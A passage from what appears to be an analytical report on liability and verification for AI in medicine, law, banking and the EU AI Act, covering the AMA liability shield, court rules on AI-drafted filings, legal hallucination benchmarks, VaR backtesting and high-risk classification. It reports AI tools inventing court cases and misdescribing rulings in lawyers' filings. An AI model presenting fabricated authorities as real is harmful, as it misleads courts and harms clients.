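The results apply less directly outside the United States. In England a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury, under the Bolam test. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions are often decisive. The German doctors in the chemotherapy study serve as a proxy for those experts. Overall, they were more lenient than the public, but they still rated rejecting standard AI advice lowest, which is some evidence that expertise does not remove the effect. However, there were only 248 of them, all from academic hospitals, and they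 judged a single cancer case.

### The American Medical Association's liability shield

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for new laws to protect doctors. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA wants to shield doctors from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. The AMA also wants hospitals, insurers and technology vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a product that then causes harm, and AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the policy would also protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or do not follow its recommendation.

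The case for shielding doctors from liability is strongest where they could not have caught the AI's error. A triage AI might underestimate a patient's urgency without the doctor ever knowing. Another might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor cannot check. Contracts can leave the doctor exposed to liability in such cases. In an Alabama lawsuit over a death, the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licence left the final decisions to doctors. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, says clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed both for rejecting good advice and for following bad advice.

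The main argument against a broad shield is that the doctor is often the only check on the AI. The FDA exempts some advisory software from review because a clinician can examine the basis of its advice. If clinicians were also not liable for failing to examine it, neither the regulator nor the courts would ensure that anyone did. *AI in the NHS*, by JMW, a law firm that writes from the claimant's perspective, warns against diluting accountability in this way and argues that doctors cannot give up their professional duties by deferring to technology. Whom the shield protects also depends largely on what "as intended" means. If a tool's instructions require the doctor to review every result, a doctor who skips the review might not be protected.

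Doctors who rely reasonably on AI already have a defence, since negligence requires unreasonable conduct. A liability shield would spare them the expense and strain of proving that defence, but it would also protect some doctors who were careless. A law that protected doctors equally whether they accepted or rejected AI advice would also give them no guidance on how much to rely on it.

Patients could also lose out. The AMA would move liability for defective products to the companies that make or sell them, but an AI can make mistakes without being defective. IDx-DR missed about 13 per cent of cases in its trial and still met the standard for authorisation. A patient harmed by an ordinary miss might have no claim against the company, or against the doctor if the doctor were shielded from liability. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* discusses one solution, making healthcare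 providers strictly liable for harm from medical AI so that patients would not have to prove anyone was at fault.

The AMA's October guidance suggests a narrower rule. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that, under the guidance, healthcare providers should assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A doctor would then not be responsible for a sorting error they never saw, but a radiologist with the time and the images to examine a flagged area would still be responsible for examining it carefully. If radiologists do examine the area carefully and still disagree with the AI, showing jurors how often its flags are wrong would reduce the penalty without any new immunity.

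## Lawyers' duty to check AI output

A lawyer who signs a court paper vouches for its contents, so a judge can punish the lawyer for citing a case that does not exist, even if the citation made no difference to the outcome. Clients can also sue lawyers for negligence, but courts can act much sooner than they can under malpractice law, which applies to a doctor's use of AI after a patient is harmed.

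The best-known early example is Mata v. Avianca. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 for submitting court opinions that an AI tool had invented. According to Vaquill, a legal AI vendor, the lawyers stood by the opinions after the court questioned them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions in which a party relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States (Vaquill, 2026), and by mid-November the count had passed 2,293 (Williams, *From Process to Evidence*, 2026). The database has therefore grown by about five cases a day this year. It leaves out invented citations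 that nobody noticed, and it can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

### Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers, published Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024, applying the ABA's model rules of conduct to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and states and courts set the rules that bind lawyers.

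Lawyers should have a reasonable understanding of what a generative AI (GAI) tool can and cannot do, with help from someone who knows it better if necessary. They must also verify its output, but how much checking is needed depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task that it performs". A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

A lawyer's own test of an AI may find no mistakes even if the AI sometimes makes them. Suppose a lawyer compares an AI's summaries of 60 leases with the originals and finds no errors. The calculation used for Utah's prescription renewals gives 95 per cent confidence only that the AI gets fewer than about 5 per cent of such summaries wrong, so the next 400 leases could still include nearly 20 bad summaries. That may be good enough for deciding which leases to read in full, but not for telling a buyer that none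 of them contains a costly clause.

The test also covers only one task. Williams imagines a lawyer who has often used a tool to summarise short documents and then asks it to draft arguments from many long ones, perhaps without realising how different the second task is. Suppliers change their models, sometimes without changing the name, so an old test may have been run on a different model from the one now in use.

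### What a signature certifies in New York

New York has about 194,000 resident lawyers, more than any other state. Its courts' rule on AI, Part 161, took effect on 1 June 2026. The text is in the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026).

Part 161 contains a policy for all New York state courts and a model rule that applies only where a court adopts it. Under the policy, courts should not prohibit lawyers and litigants from using AI to prepare court papers, or require them to disclose that they did. The New York Unified Court System's notice of 2 June, however, describes the model rule's review requirement as if it applied in every court.

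In every New York court, a signature certifies that a paper contains no false statement of material fact and no frivolous legal argument, whether or not AI was involved. Where a court has adopted the model rule, anyone who used AI also certifies that they carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". According to Mondaq's *The More Things Change, the More They Stay the Same*, the committee that proposed the rule said it created no new duty, because the existing rules already required people to review their papers for accuracy.

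The model rule's certificate covers the result of the check as well as the effort, so a lawyer who checks carefully but misses an invented case has still certified something untrue, although the court can decide whether to impose a sanction. The rule also makes no exception for tools that have done well in tests. But the certificate is narrow, because a real case that the AI has misdescribed is not clearly "fabricated". The lawyer's other duties have to cover that error. A rule change mentioned in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) is broader and requires filers to verify that their authorities exist and "are accurately cited".

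### The evidence these duties call for

James Bryan Williams, who works for New York's Appellate Division, studied the state's court rules, bar association reports and training materials on AI. Williams matches each of a lawyer's main duties to a concept from research on automation:

| Lawyer's duty | Concept |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the tool can and cannot do | Calibration: confidence in the tool matches its abilities |
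| Verify in proportion to the tool and the task | Functional specificity: a separate judgement for each function |
| Review the output before filing it | The reliance decision: accept the output or override it |

Together, these amount to appropriate reliance. The documents that impose the duties deal only with conduct and do not mention trust.

To rely on a tool appropriately, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely someone is to notice them. The checking rule depends on these three things and on the effort of checking. Williams finds that existing studies of legal AI measure only how often particular tools fail, at a single point in time. That is slightly too harsh, since researchers have begun to test how well software can detect bad citations, but there is still very little evidence on which errors lawyers themselves catch.

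### Invented cases and missed precedents

Williams divides the errors in AI-drafted papers into errors of commission, where the draft contains something wrong, and errors of omission, where it leaves out something important. (The FDA uses the same terms for mistakes by clinicians, not for mistakes in the output.)

If an AI drafts a brief with 20 citations for a state trial court in Brooklyn, a lawyer who spends two minutes looking up each one in a legal database will finish in 40 minutes. At $300 an hour, the check costs $200. It would reveal an invented case such as "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173", which a lawyer cited in a federal court in Brooklyn.

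The draft also leaves out a binding ruling. The Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeal court, has four regional departments, and a Brooklyn trial court must follow the Second Department. The AI based its argument on cases from the First Department, which covers Manhattan, but a Second Department ruling goes the other way. The remaining citations are real, and the cases support what the brief says about them. Nothing in the draft points to the missing ruling, so the lawyer will find it only by researching the question again, which costs $1,800 if it takes six hours.

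Under the checking rule, lookups are worthwhile at much lower stakes than fresh research. If 2 per cent of such drafts contain an invented case and lookups catch 95 per cent of those cases, the lookups are worthwhile when filing an invented case would cost more than about $10,500. If 5 per cent of drafts miss a controlling case and fresh research finds 80 per cent of those cases, the research is worthwhile only when the omission would cost more than $45,000. The research also takes up most of the time that the AI saved.

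Williams reports that a New York judge has named the neglect of controlling Appellate Division decisions as a major problem with AI-generated filings. A lawyer can reduce this risk without repeating all the research. A search limited to Second Department rulings on the point that decides the motion would take much less than six hours and might catch the worst omissions. The other side's lawyers also have a reason to look for missed precedents, but they are not a reliable check. In Dec v. Mullin, a federal appeal decided in March 2026, opposing counsel failed to notice that two cases did not exist.

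Some errors of commission are also hard to catch. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable, because the case must also support that claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of proceedings. Charlotin's database lists one invented case and four misrepresented ones in a British immigration case from November 2025. A lookup would expose the invented case, but someone would have to read the other four to find that they were misrepresented.

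Software can do some of this checking. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI detectors on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. According to Williams's summary, the detectors reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. The detector that caught the most errors found 83 per cent of them, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct.

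### Current error rates

Many lawyers still quote a Stanford test from 2024, published as *Hallucination‐Free?* (2025), in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of questions. Those products have since changed, and newer tests have had more mixed results.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a set of legal texts and a language model answers from what it finds. They asked 317 questions about the EU's data protection law and Luxembourg's civil code. The best system, built on GPT-5, made at least one unsupported claim in 20 per cent of its answers on data protection and 8 per cent of those on the civil code. The worst result was 48 per cent, from a system built on a small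 Llama model.

These rates are high partly because legal answers contain many claims. The best system's answers on data protection had about 18 claims each, and on average 1.5 per cent of the claims in an answer were unsupported. A lawyer who spot-checked one claim per answer would usually find nothing wrong, even though one answer in five contained an error. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better, though Williams notes that in the tests by Liu and colleagues, newer models did not always invent less than older ones.

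In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested commercial tools for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state lets people start a business while receiving benefits. The reference answers came from a survey by government lawyers. Some of the team had helped to build STARA, a research tool.

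| Tool | Answers that were right | Existing provisions found | "Yes" answers that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92% | 89% | 94% |

Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI have similar accuracy but need different kinds of checking. Westlaw AI's errors were mostly provisions that did not exist or did not apply, which a lawyer could catch by opening the statutes it cited. Lexis+ AI was slightly more accurate, but its errors were mostly omissions, which would be harder to find. It missed 71 per cent of the provisions on the list.

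The corrections were necessary because the government lawyers, whose survey takes a team more than six months, had missed 135 provisions that STARA found. Afane and colleagues checked the reference answers thoroughly only where STARA's results differed from them, so the commercial tools' true scores are uncertain. They also had to shorten the background they gave Westlaw AI because it accepted only 300 characters. A 50-state survey is probably harder than most everyday research.

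Lawyers working without AI also make many mistakes on ordinary questions. Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with lawyers on 200 US legal research questions in 2025. The lawyers averaged 71 per cent for accuracy and the AI products scored between 79 and 81 per cent, according to figures reposted by Xira. A lawyer who redoes an AI's research by hand may therefore fail to correct its mistakes, and may sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one.

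### Procedure in place of evidence

In New York, one training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a bar association report tells legal aid organisations to measure error rates themselves. But the New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available.

Williams finds that institutions rely on procedures such as written policies, training, small private trials and mandatory human review. These are easy to audit, but a lawyer cannot learn from them where a tool is likely to fail. The court system's approval process has the same weakness, because approval of a tool for judges and staff means only that it is technologically safe, not that it suits a particular legal task. The court system does tell judges and staff that general-purpose AI is unsuitable for legal research and writing, but Part 161 puts no such limit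 on lawyers.

Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that invented citations have continued despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Williams's main example is Withers v. City of Aberdeen, a Mississippi case from June 2026. A law firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers still filed papers containing hallucinations. According to Williams, the policy failed because it did not say how much checking the tool and task required.

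Withers only weakly supports Williams's argument if the errors were invented cases, because a lawyer can look up a citation without data on error rates. A firm could prevent most of these errors by having someone open every cited case before filing. The argument is much stronger for misdescribed rulings and missed precedents, where checking takes longer and a lawyer has to choose what to examine.

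Lawyers do have good evidence of how well one kind of AI works. In large lawsuits, they use technology-assisted review to find relevant documents, and courts have accepted it for more than a decade. The set of documents is fixed, and people can label a sample at reasonable cost to estimate what share of the relevant documents the software finds. Courts also accept that the software will miss some documents, whereas a single invented case in a brief is a serious failure.

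Statistical methods can apply to generated documents even though each document is unique. Williams argues that this uniqueness rules them out, but every patient's retina is also unique, and the IDx-DR trial still measured how often the system was wrong across hundreds of patients. The main difficulty is that it is expensive to get experts to agree on the right answers for hundreds of legal briefs, and to do it again when the model changes.

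### Checking everything or checking in proportion

Federal courts are strict about citations. In Mercante v. Tarzia, decided in Brooklyn in October 2026, the judge held that lawyers must "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" every authority they rely on. The lawyer had cited the invented A.M. case and admitted using AI to find cases without checking them. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn’t An Excuse* (2026) reports that the judge found a violation of Rule 11, the federal rule on what a signature certifies, but imposed no sanction. The lawyer had earlier been warned that another false citation would lead to a sanction.

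In Dec v. Mullin, the lawyer also received only a reprimand. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations* (2026) explains that the errors were unintentional, the lawyer was sorry, and the invented cases supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

In Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a lawyer filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist, then filed more false citations after the court had demanded an explanation. According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never personally checked the citations. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the client lost the case. In October the judge also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

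The strict position has two advantages. Lawyers can follow it without knowing a tool's error rate, and it compensates for their bearing only part of the loss from an error. In Flycatcher, the client lost the lawsuit, and the judge and the other side's lawyers spent time on cases that did not exist. A lawyer who considered only their own risk would therefore check too little, like the employee in the earlier example.

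No single checking rule could work for everything lawyers do with AI. A lawyer who had to read all 10,000 documents in a file to confirm an AI's summaries would have no reason to use the AI. Checking every citation may also create false confidence, since a brief can pass the check and still omit the case that decides the matter.

The proportional approach allows for these differences, but it depends on evidence that lawyers mostly lack. It can also lead them to treat long use as testing. A lawyer who has used a tool for a year without trouble may have missed its mistakes.

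Both approaches should require lawyers to check every citation in a court filing. The proportional approach requires it because looking up a case takes minutes and the possible loss is large. For internal summaries and first drafts, the proportional approach is better, as long as the lawyer has tested the tool on similar work. Neither approach does much to address missed precedents. A duty to search separately for controlling decisions on the main points would help more than another instruction to review the draft carefully.

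Lawyers may not be able to avoid the problem by refusing to use AI. A New York bar task force has raised the possibility that they have a duty to use it, much as English law might require radiologists to use it.

### People without lawyers

New York's rules on signatures also bind people who represent themselves. Where a court has adopted the model rule, a tenant who uses a chatbot to fight eviction makes the same certification as a law firm. Many people who represent themselves have no better source of help. A 2022 survey that Williams cites found that low-income Americans get too little or no legal help with 92 per cent of their civil legal problems.

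People without legal training are also likely to get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that they often describe their problems in everyday language or start from a mistaken idea of the law, which the AI may accept and build on. A tenant might ask how to use a "90-day right to withhold rent" and receive a confident explanation of a right that doesn't exist. Das and colleagues found that questions with false premises were particularly likely to produce unsupported claims, and that questions typical of legal experts generally produced fewer unsupported claims than questions typical of ordinary citizens.

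Checking is also harder for litigants without lawyers. A lawyer can look up a case in Westlaw or Lexis, but many of these litigants have only free databases. *Who Checks the Citations?* looked up 27,949 citations from real briefs in CourtListener, a free database, and could not find 2,854 of them, about 10 per cent. Most of these were in Westlaw's or Lexis's own citation formats. A litigant who finds no match therefore cannot tell whether the case is invented or behind a paywall. Even with the full text, they may not be able to tell whether the case supports their argument. Williams found no research on how well people without lawyers can judge AI-generated legal writing.

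The strict rule therefore places the heaviest burden on the people least able to comply. The proportional approach is hardly easier for them, since someone fighting a single eviction has no earlier cases to test the tool on. Legal aid organisations could do some testing, but few have the staff to do it well, and each would be repeating the others' work.

Exempting these litigants from the duty would not solve the problem, because a false citation wastes the court's time and can harm the other side, who may not have a lawyer either. Banning AI would deprive them of a tool that can turn an incoherent complaint into one a judge can follow. Courts could instead keep the duty but be lenient with a first honest mistake, as the judges in Mercante and Dec were even with trained lawyers. They could also look up the citations when a filing arrives and return it for correction if any do not exist. That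 would take a clerk with database access a few minutes, though it would not find a precedent the AI had missed.

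## Banks: testing models against their own predictions

Banks that trade in financial markets can test some of their models against actual losses. Each day a model predicts how much the bank could lose, and the next day the bank checks whether it lost more. If losses exceed the predictions too often, regulators make the bank hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Most of a bank's other models, including the language models that now draft documents and answer customers, have no such test.

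### Value at risk and the backtest

Value at risk (VaR) is a bank's estimate of the loss it expects to exceed on only a small share of trading days. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, but VaR does not indicate how much more.

This is a claim about frequency, like a forecaster's 70 per cent chance of rain, so a regulator can check the model's calibration by counting the days on which the loss exceeds VaR, known as exceptions. An accurate model should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days.

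The Basel Committee sets international standards that national regulators write into their own rules. Its *Internal models approach* requires banks to count exceptions in two ways. One count uses the bank's actual results, and the other uses the results it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions, because VaR is calculated for those positions. The higher count determines the bank's zone. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank cannot lower its count by losing records.

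| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Capital multiplier | Chance that an accurate model lands here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 89.2 per cent |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8 per cent |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03 per cent |

Some rulebooks, such as the Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting*, call the middle zone yellow.

The multiplier applies to the capital figure from the bank's own models. If that figure is $100 million, the bank needs roughly $150 million in the green zone, $170 million with five exceptions and $200 million with ten. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model's VaR covers only 98 per cent of days. If daily results followed a bell curve, VaR would have to be about 13 per cent higher to cover 99 per cent, and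 the multiplier rises by the same proportion. The regulator therefore still relies on the model but corrects for its apparent underestimate of risk.

In the red zone, the supervisor must raise the multiplier and may ban the model. An individual trading desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year has to calculate its capital with the regulators' standard formula instead of the bank's own model.

### False alarms and missed faults

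If each day has a chance q of being an exception, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

**[250! ÷ (k! × (250 − k)!)] × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k)**

If q is 1 per cent, the chance of four or fewer exceptions is 89.2 per cent. An accurate model therefore lands outside the green zone in about one year in nine. Over ten separate years, it has a 68 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

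The test also misses many faulty models:

| Share of days the model's VaR really covers | Expected exceptions | Chance of staying green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99 per cent (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2 per cent |
| 98 per cent | 5 | 43.9 per cent |
| 97 per cent | 7.5 | 12.8 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 12.5 | 0.5 per cent |

A bank whose model covers only 98 per cent of days has twice as many large losses as the model predicts, but it passes the test nearly half the time. Starting the amber zone at seven exceptions would cut false alarms to 1.4 per cent, but the 98 per cent model would stay in the green zone 76.4 per cent of the time. The Basel Committee rejected a single pass mark because no threshold keeps both false alarms and undetected faulty models rare. Before acting on an amber result, supervisors should encourage the bank to supply more information about its model.

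The reliability of an alarm also depends on how common faulty models are, just as the reliability of a positive IDx-DR result depends on the disease rate. Suppose 90 banks have accurate models and ten have models that cover 98 per cent of days. In an average year, about ten of the accurate models and six of the faulty ones would fall outside the green zone, so nearly two-thirds of the alarms would be false. With such weak evidence, a modest increase in capital is a more sensible response than a ban.

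A longer test would separate the two groups better. Over 1,000 days, the Committee's method would start the amber zone at 15 exceptions, and the 98 per cent model would stay green only about 10 per cent of the time. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the bank would probably have changed the model.

Passing the backtest is also only limited evidence that a model is good. Losses tend to cluster in crises, so the days are not independent. The count ignores how far each loss exceeded VaR. It also catches only models that understate risk. A bank that greatly overstated its VaR would have no exceptions and stay in the green zone, although it might have to hold extra capital. A model that gave the same VaR every day could have the right number of exceptions over the year without distinguishing calm days from dangerous ones. The AI that attached "50 per cent" to every answer had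 the same weakness.

### Model risk management

Credit models are tested in the same way, but more slowly. A bank might predict that 2 per cent of a group of borrowers will default within a year, then count how many did. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper from the European Banking Authority, notes that EU law requires regular validation, including backtesting, of the credit models banks use to set their capital. (The EU AI Act also treats scoring people for credit as a high-risk use.) But each group gives one result a year instead of 250, and a recession can make many borrowers default together.

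For models in general, banks use model risk management, a set of procedures for deciding which models to examine and how closely. The best-known guidance on it was SR 11-7, which the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in April 2011. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, published as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

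The new guidance keeps the main parts of the approach. A bank lists its models in an inventory, with enough detail to understand the risks of each. It then judges each model's materiality, which depends on how much business the model affects and what the bank uses it for. A model that sets capital for a large mortgage portfolio would need rigorous review, while an inventory entry and performance monitoring might be enough for one that forecasts branch visits. The guidance does not specify the number of materiality tiers or the checks for each.

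Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. Reviewers examine whether the design makes sense and, where they can, compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. Banks continue to monitor the model afterwards, because one that worked for one set of customers or market conditions may fail in another.

The principle behind these practices is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people who can get a model changed. They need enough expertise to find its faults, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the bank for others to act on their findings. These conditions are useful for any human check on AI. In Utah, for example, Doctronic's own doctors had the expertise to review its renewals but lacked independence.

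However, the guidance sets no minimum number of faults that the challengers should find, and banks choose their own thresholds for acceptable performance. As with the FDA's exemption for advisory software, nobody has to measure what share of errors the check catches.

The guidance also has little force. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. By contrast, a tenth exception in the backtest automatically raises a bank's capital requirement.

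SR 26-2 covers traditional models and simpler AI, but a footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can act on their own) as "novel and rapidly evolving". Even without the footnote, language models would fit the guidance poorly, because it defines a model as a method that produces "quantitative estimates", and a written credit memo is not a quantitative estimate.

### Why a credit memo has no backtest

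Suppose a bank uses a language model to write memos that summarise a business borrower's finances and recommend whether to lend. The bank approves 500 of these loans a year, and 2 per cent normally default within the first year, so it expects 10 defaults. If poor memos raised the rate to 3 per cent, it would expect 15.

If the bank set an alarm at 15 defaults, it would go off in about 8 per cent of years when the memos were fine and fail to go off in about 46 per cent of years when they were bad, even if defaults were independent of one another. The bank would also have to wait at least a year for each result, and many business loans fail later than that. By then the supplier may have replaced the language model.

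A default is also weak evidence of the memo's quality. A good memo may recommend a reasonable loan to a company that later loses its biggest customer, and a loan officer may have overruled a bad memo. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the default figures don't include cases where the AI wrongly recommended refusing a sound business.

Some parts of the memo are easier to test. If it gives the borrower's debt as $4 million and the accounts show $14 million, a reviewer can find the error the same day. A bank could measure the rate of such errors from a few hundred memos. It could also ask the AI for a probability of default and test that number as it would test any other credit model. Neither test would show whether the memo had left out an important risk or weighed the evidence sensibly.

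When a chatbot advises customers, it may be unclear what a correct outcome is. Suppose it suggests that a customer keep six months' wages in cash before buying shares. If shares then rise by 20 per cent, the customer would have been richer without the advice, but the advice may still have been sound for someone who could lose their job. Scoring the chatbot by how often customers made money would favour risky recommendations in a rising market.

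Whether a bank can backtest a language model depends more on the task than on the technology. A backtest needs a specific prediction, a clear outcome that arrives soon, and many similar cases. Some jobs a language model could do meet these conditions. If a bank used one to decide which suspicious payments to release, customers would report many of the frauds within weeks, and the bank could count the mistakes. It would have to restart the count after any significant change to the model.

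### What US supervisors ask instead

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, leaving banks to choose their own controls for it, and American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for this. In June, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported that examiners were still asking about AI in areas such as lending and sanctions checks, relying on existing frameworks, including model risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin promised a formal request for information on how banks use AI.

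On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers, from Tier 1 for systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or the bank's finances to Tier 4 for tools under human control that expose no customer or financial data. As in aviation, both the consequences of failure and the system's authority matter. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the OCC's example of a simple program that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts.

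The OCC recognises that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary or a supplier can change it, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). It also wants human oversight to be effective. Greenberg Traurig notes that reviewers may need the information, time and authority to stop an action, and that having to approve large volumes can undermine their review. For example, an employee who must approve 400 payments in an eight-hour shift has an average of 72 seconds for each.

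However, the framework does not set the controls for each tier or create new requirements. EASA caps critical uses of machine learning, whereas an OCC examiner has to judge each case.

### The UK's technology-neutral approach

The UK's main guidance on models does not exclude generative AI. *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for banks that have approval to use their own models to calculate capital. In a letter to ministers on 1 April, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank, described the principles as "technology-agnostic" and said they deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The Bank planned to build on them during 2026.

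This avoids the gap in the US guidance, but it does not tell banks how to test a language model. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms said their usual approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI spread. That approach emphasises understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs, which they considered untenable for increasingly complex AI. Several wanted to put more weight on testing and monitoring what whole systems do. Most firms nevertheless saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

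The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK firms treat customers, also prefers to rely on existing rules. In October it published examples of good and bad practice, including one firm that used AI to refine its replies to complaints. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the firm first tried the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Such a test is quick and cheap, but a clear reply can still be wrong, so the firm would need to check accuracy separately.

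So far, firms mostly limit what AI can do alone. A survey by the Bank and the FCA, published in October, had 196 respondents, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Among those that completed it, 80 per cent had deployed AI agents but only 2 per cent had given any of them broad autonomy, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to make high-impact decisions such as executing trades or starting payments, even counting planned uses.

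Independent checking is weaker. Outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the AI systems that firms considered highly material, and 81 per cent of firms relied on the supplier's assurances and contract terms for these systems. Data controls before launch were also more common than monitoring after launch, when a bank would discover that a supplier's update had made the system worse.

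## The EU AI Act: one set of risk categories for many sectors

The European Union's AI Act applies one set of risk tiers to medicine, banking, education, policing and many other fields. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages until 2028. The Act bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. It allows high-risk uses if companies meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. For chatbots and AI-generated images, the main duty is to tell people that AI is involved. The Act places few obligations on most other AI.

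The high-risk tier has no levels within it. Software that marks school exams and AI that detects cancer fall under the same articles on oversight and accuracy, whereas aviation regulators distinguish five classes of failure and demand different evidence for each. What the Act requires of a system therefore depends heavily on whether its use counts as high-risk, and on how people interpret words like "appropriate" for that use.

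### How a use becomes high-risk

The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the rules. They do not bind the courts, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor. A system's risk category depends on its intended purpose, as its provider (usually the developer) describes it in instructions, contracts and advertising.

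The Act classes some AI as high-risk because it is a regulated product or part of one. To qualify this way, the AI must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws that the Act names, or a safety component of one, and the product must need an assessment by an outside body. These laws cover products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. A safety component is one that is meant to prevent harm or whose failure would endanger people. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although it is meant to save energy, it is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because a fault would just mean a cold house or a higher bill.

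Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that medical devices must meet the Act's full high-risk rules, while for cars and civil aviation the Act relies on sector law to add the AI requirements. This is why EASA is writing its own AI requirements for aviation.

Other AI is high-risk if its use is on a list that covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services, policing and the courts. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it. The list includes AI that helps judges research the facts and the law, but generally not AI that helps a law firm prepare a client's case, even though an invented citation could cause the client to lose.

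A provider can exempt a system with a listed use if the system does only one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate files
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as polishing a text
- looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as a teacher's grades, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
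- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing documents.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify but must still register the system in an EU database, according to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*.

Adding a human check does not take a system out of the high-risk tier. The European Commission reasons that a person's involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. By contrast, the FDA exempts some advisory software partly because a clinician can review it.

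### Classifying three examples

| Question | Credit scorer for mortgages | AI that diagnoses eye disease from photographs | Tool that sorts visa documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
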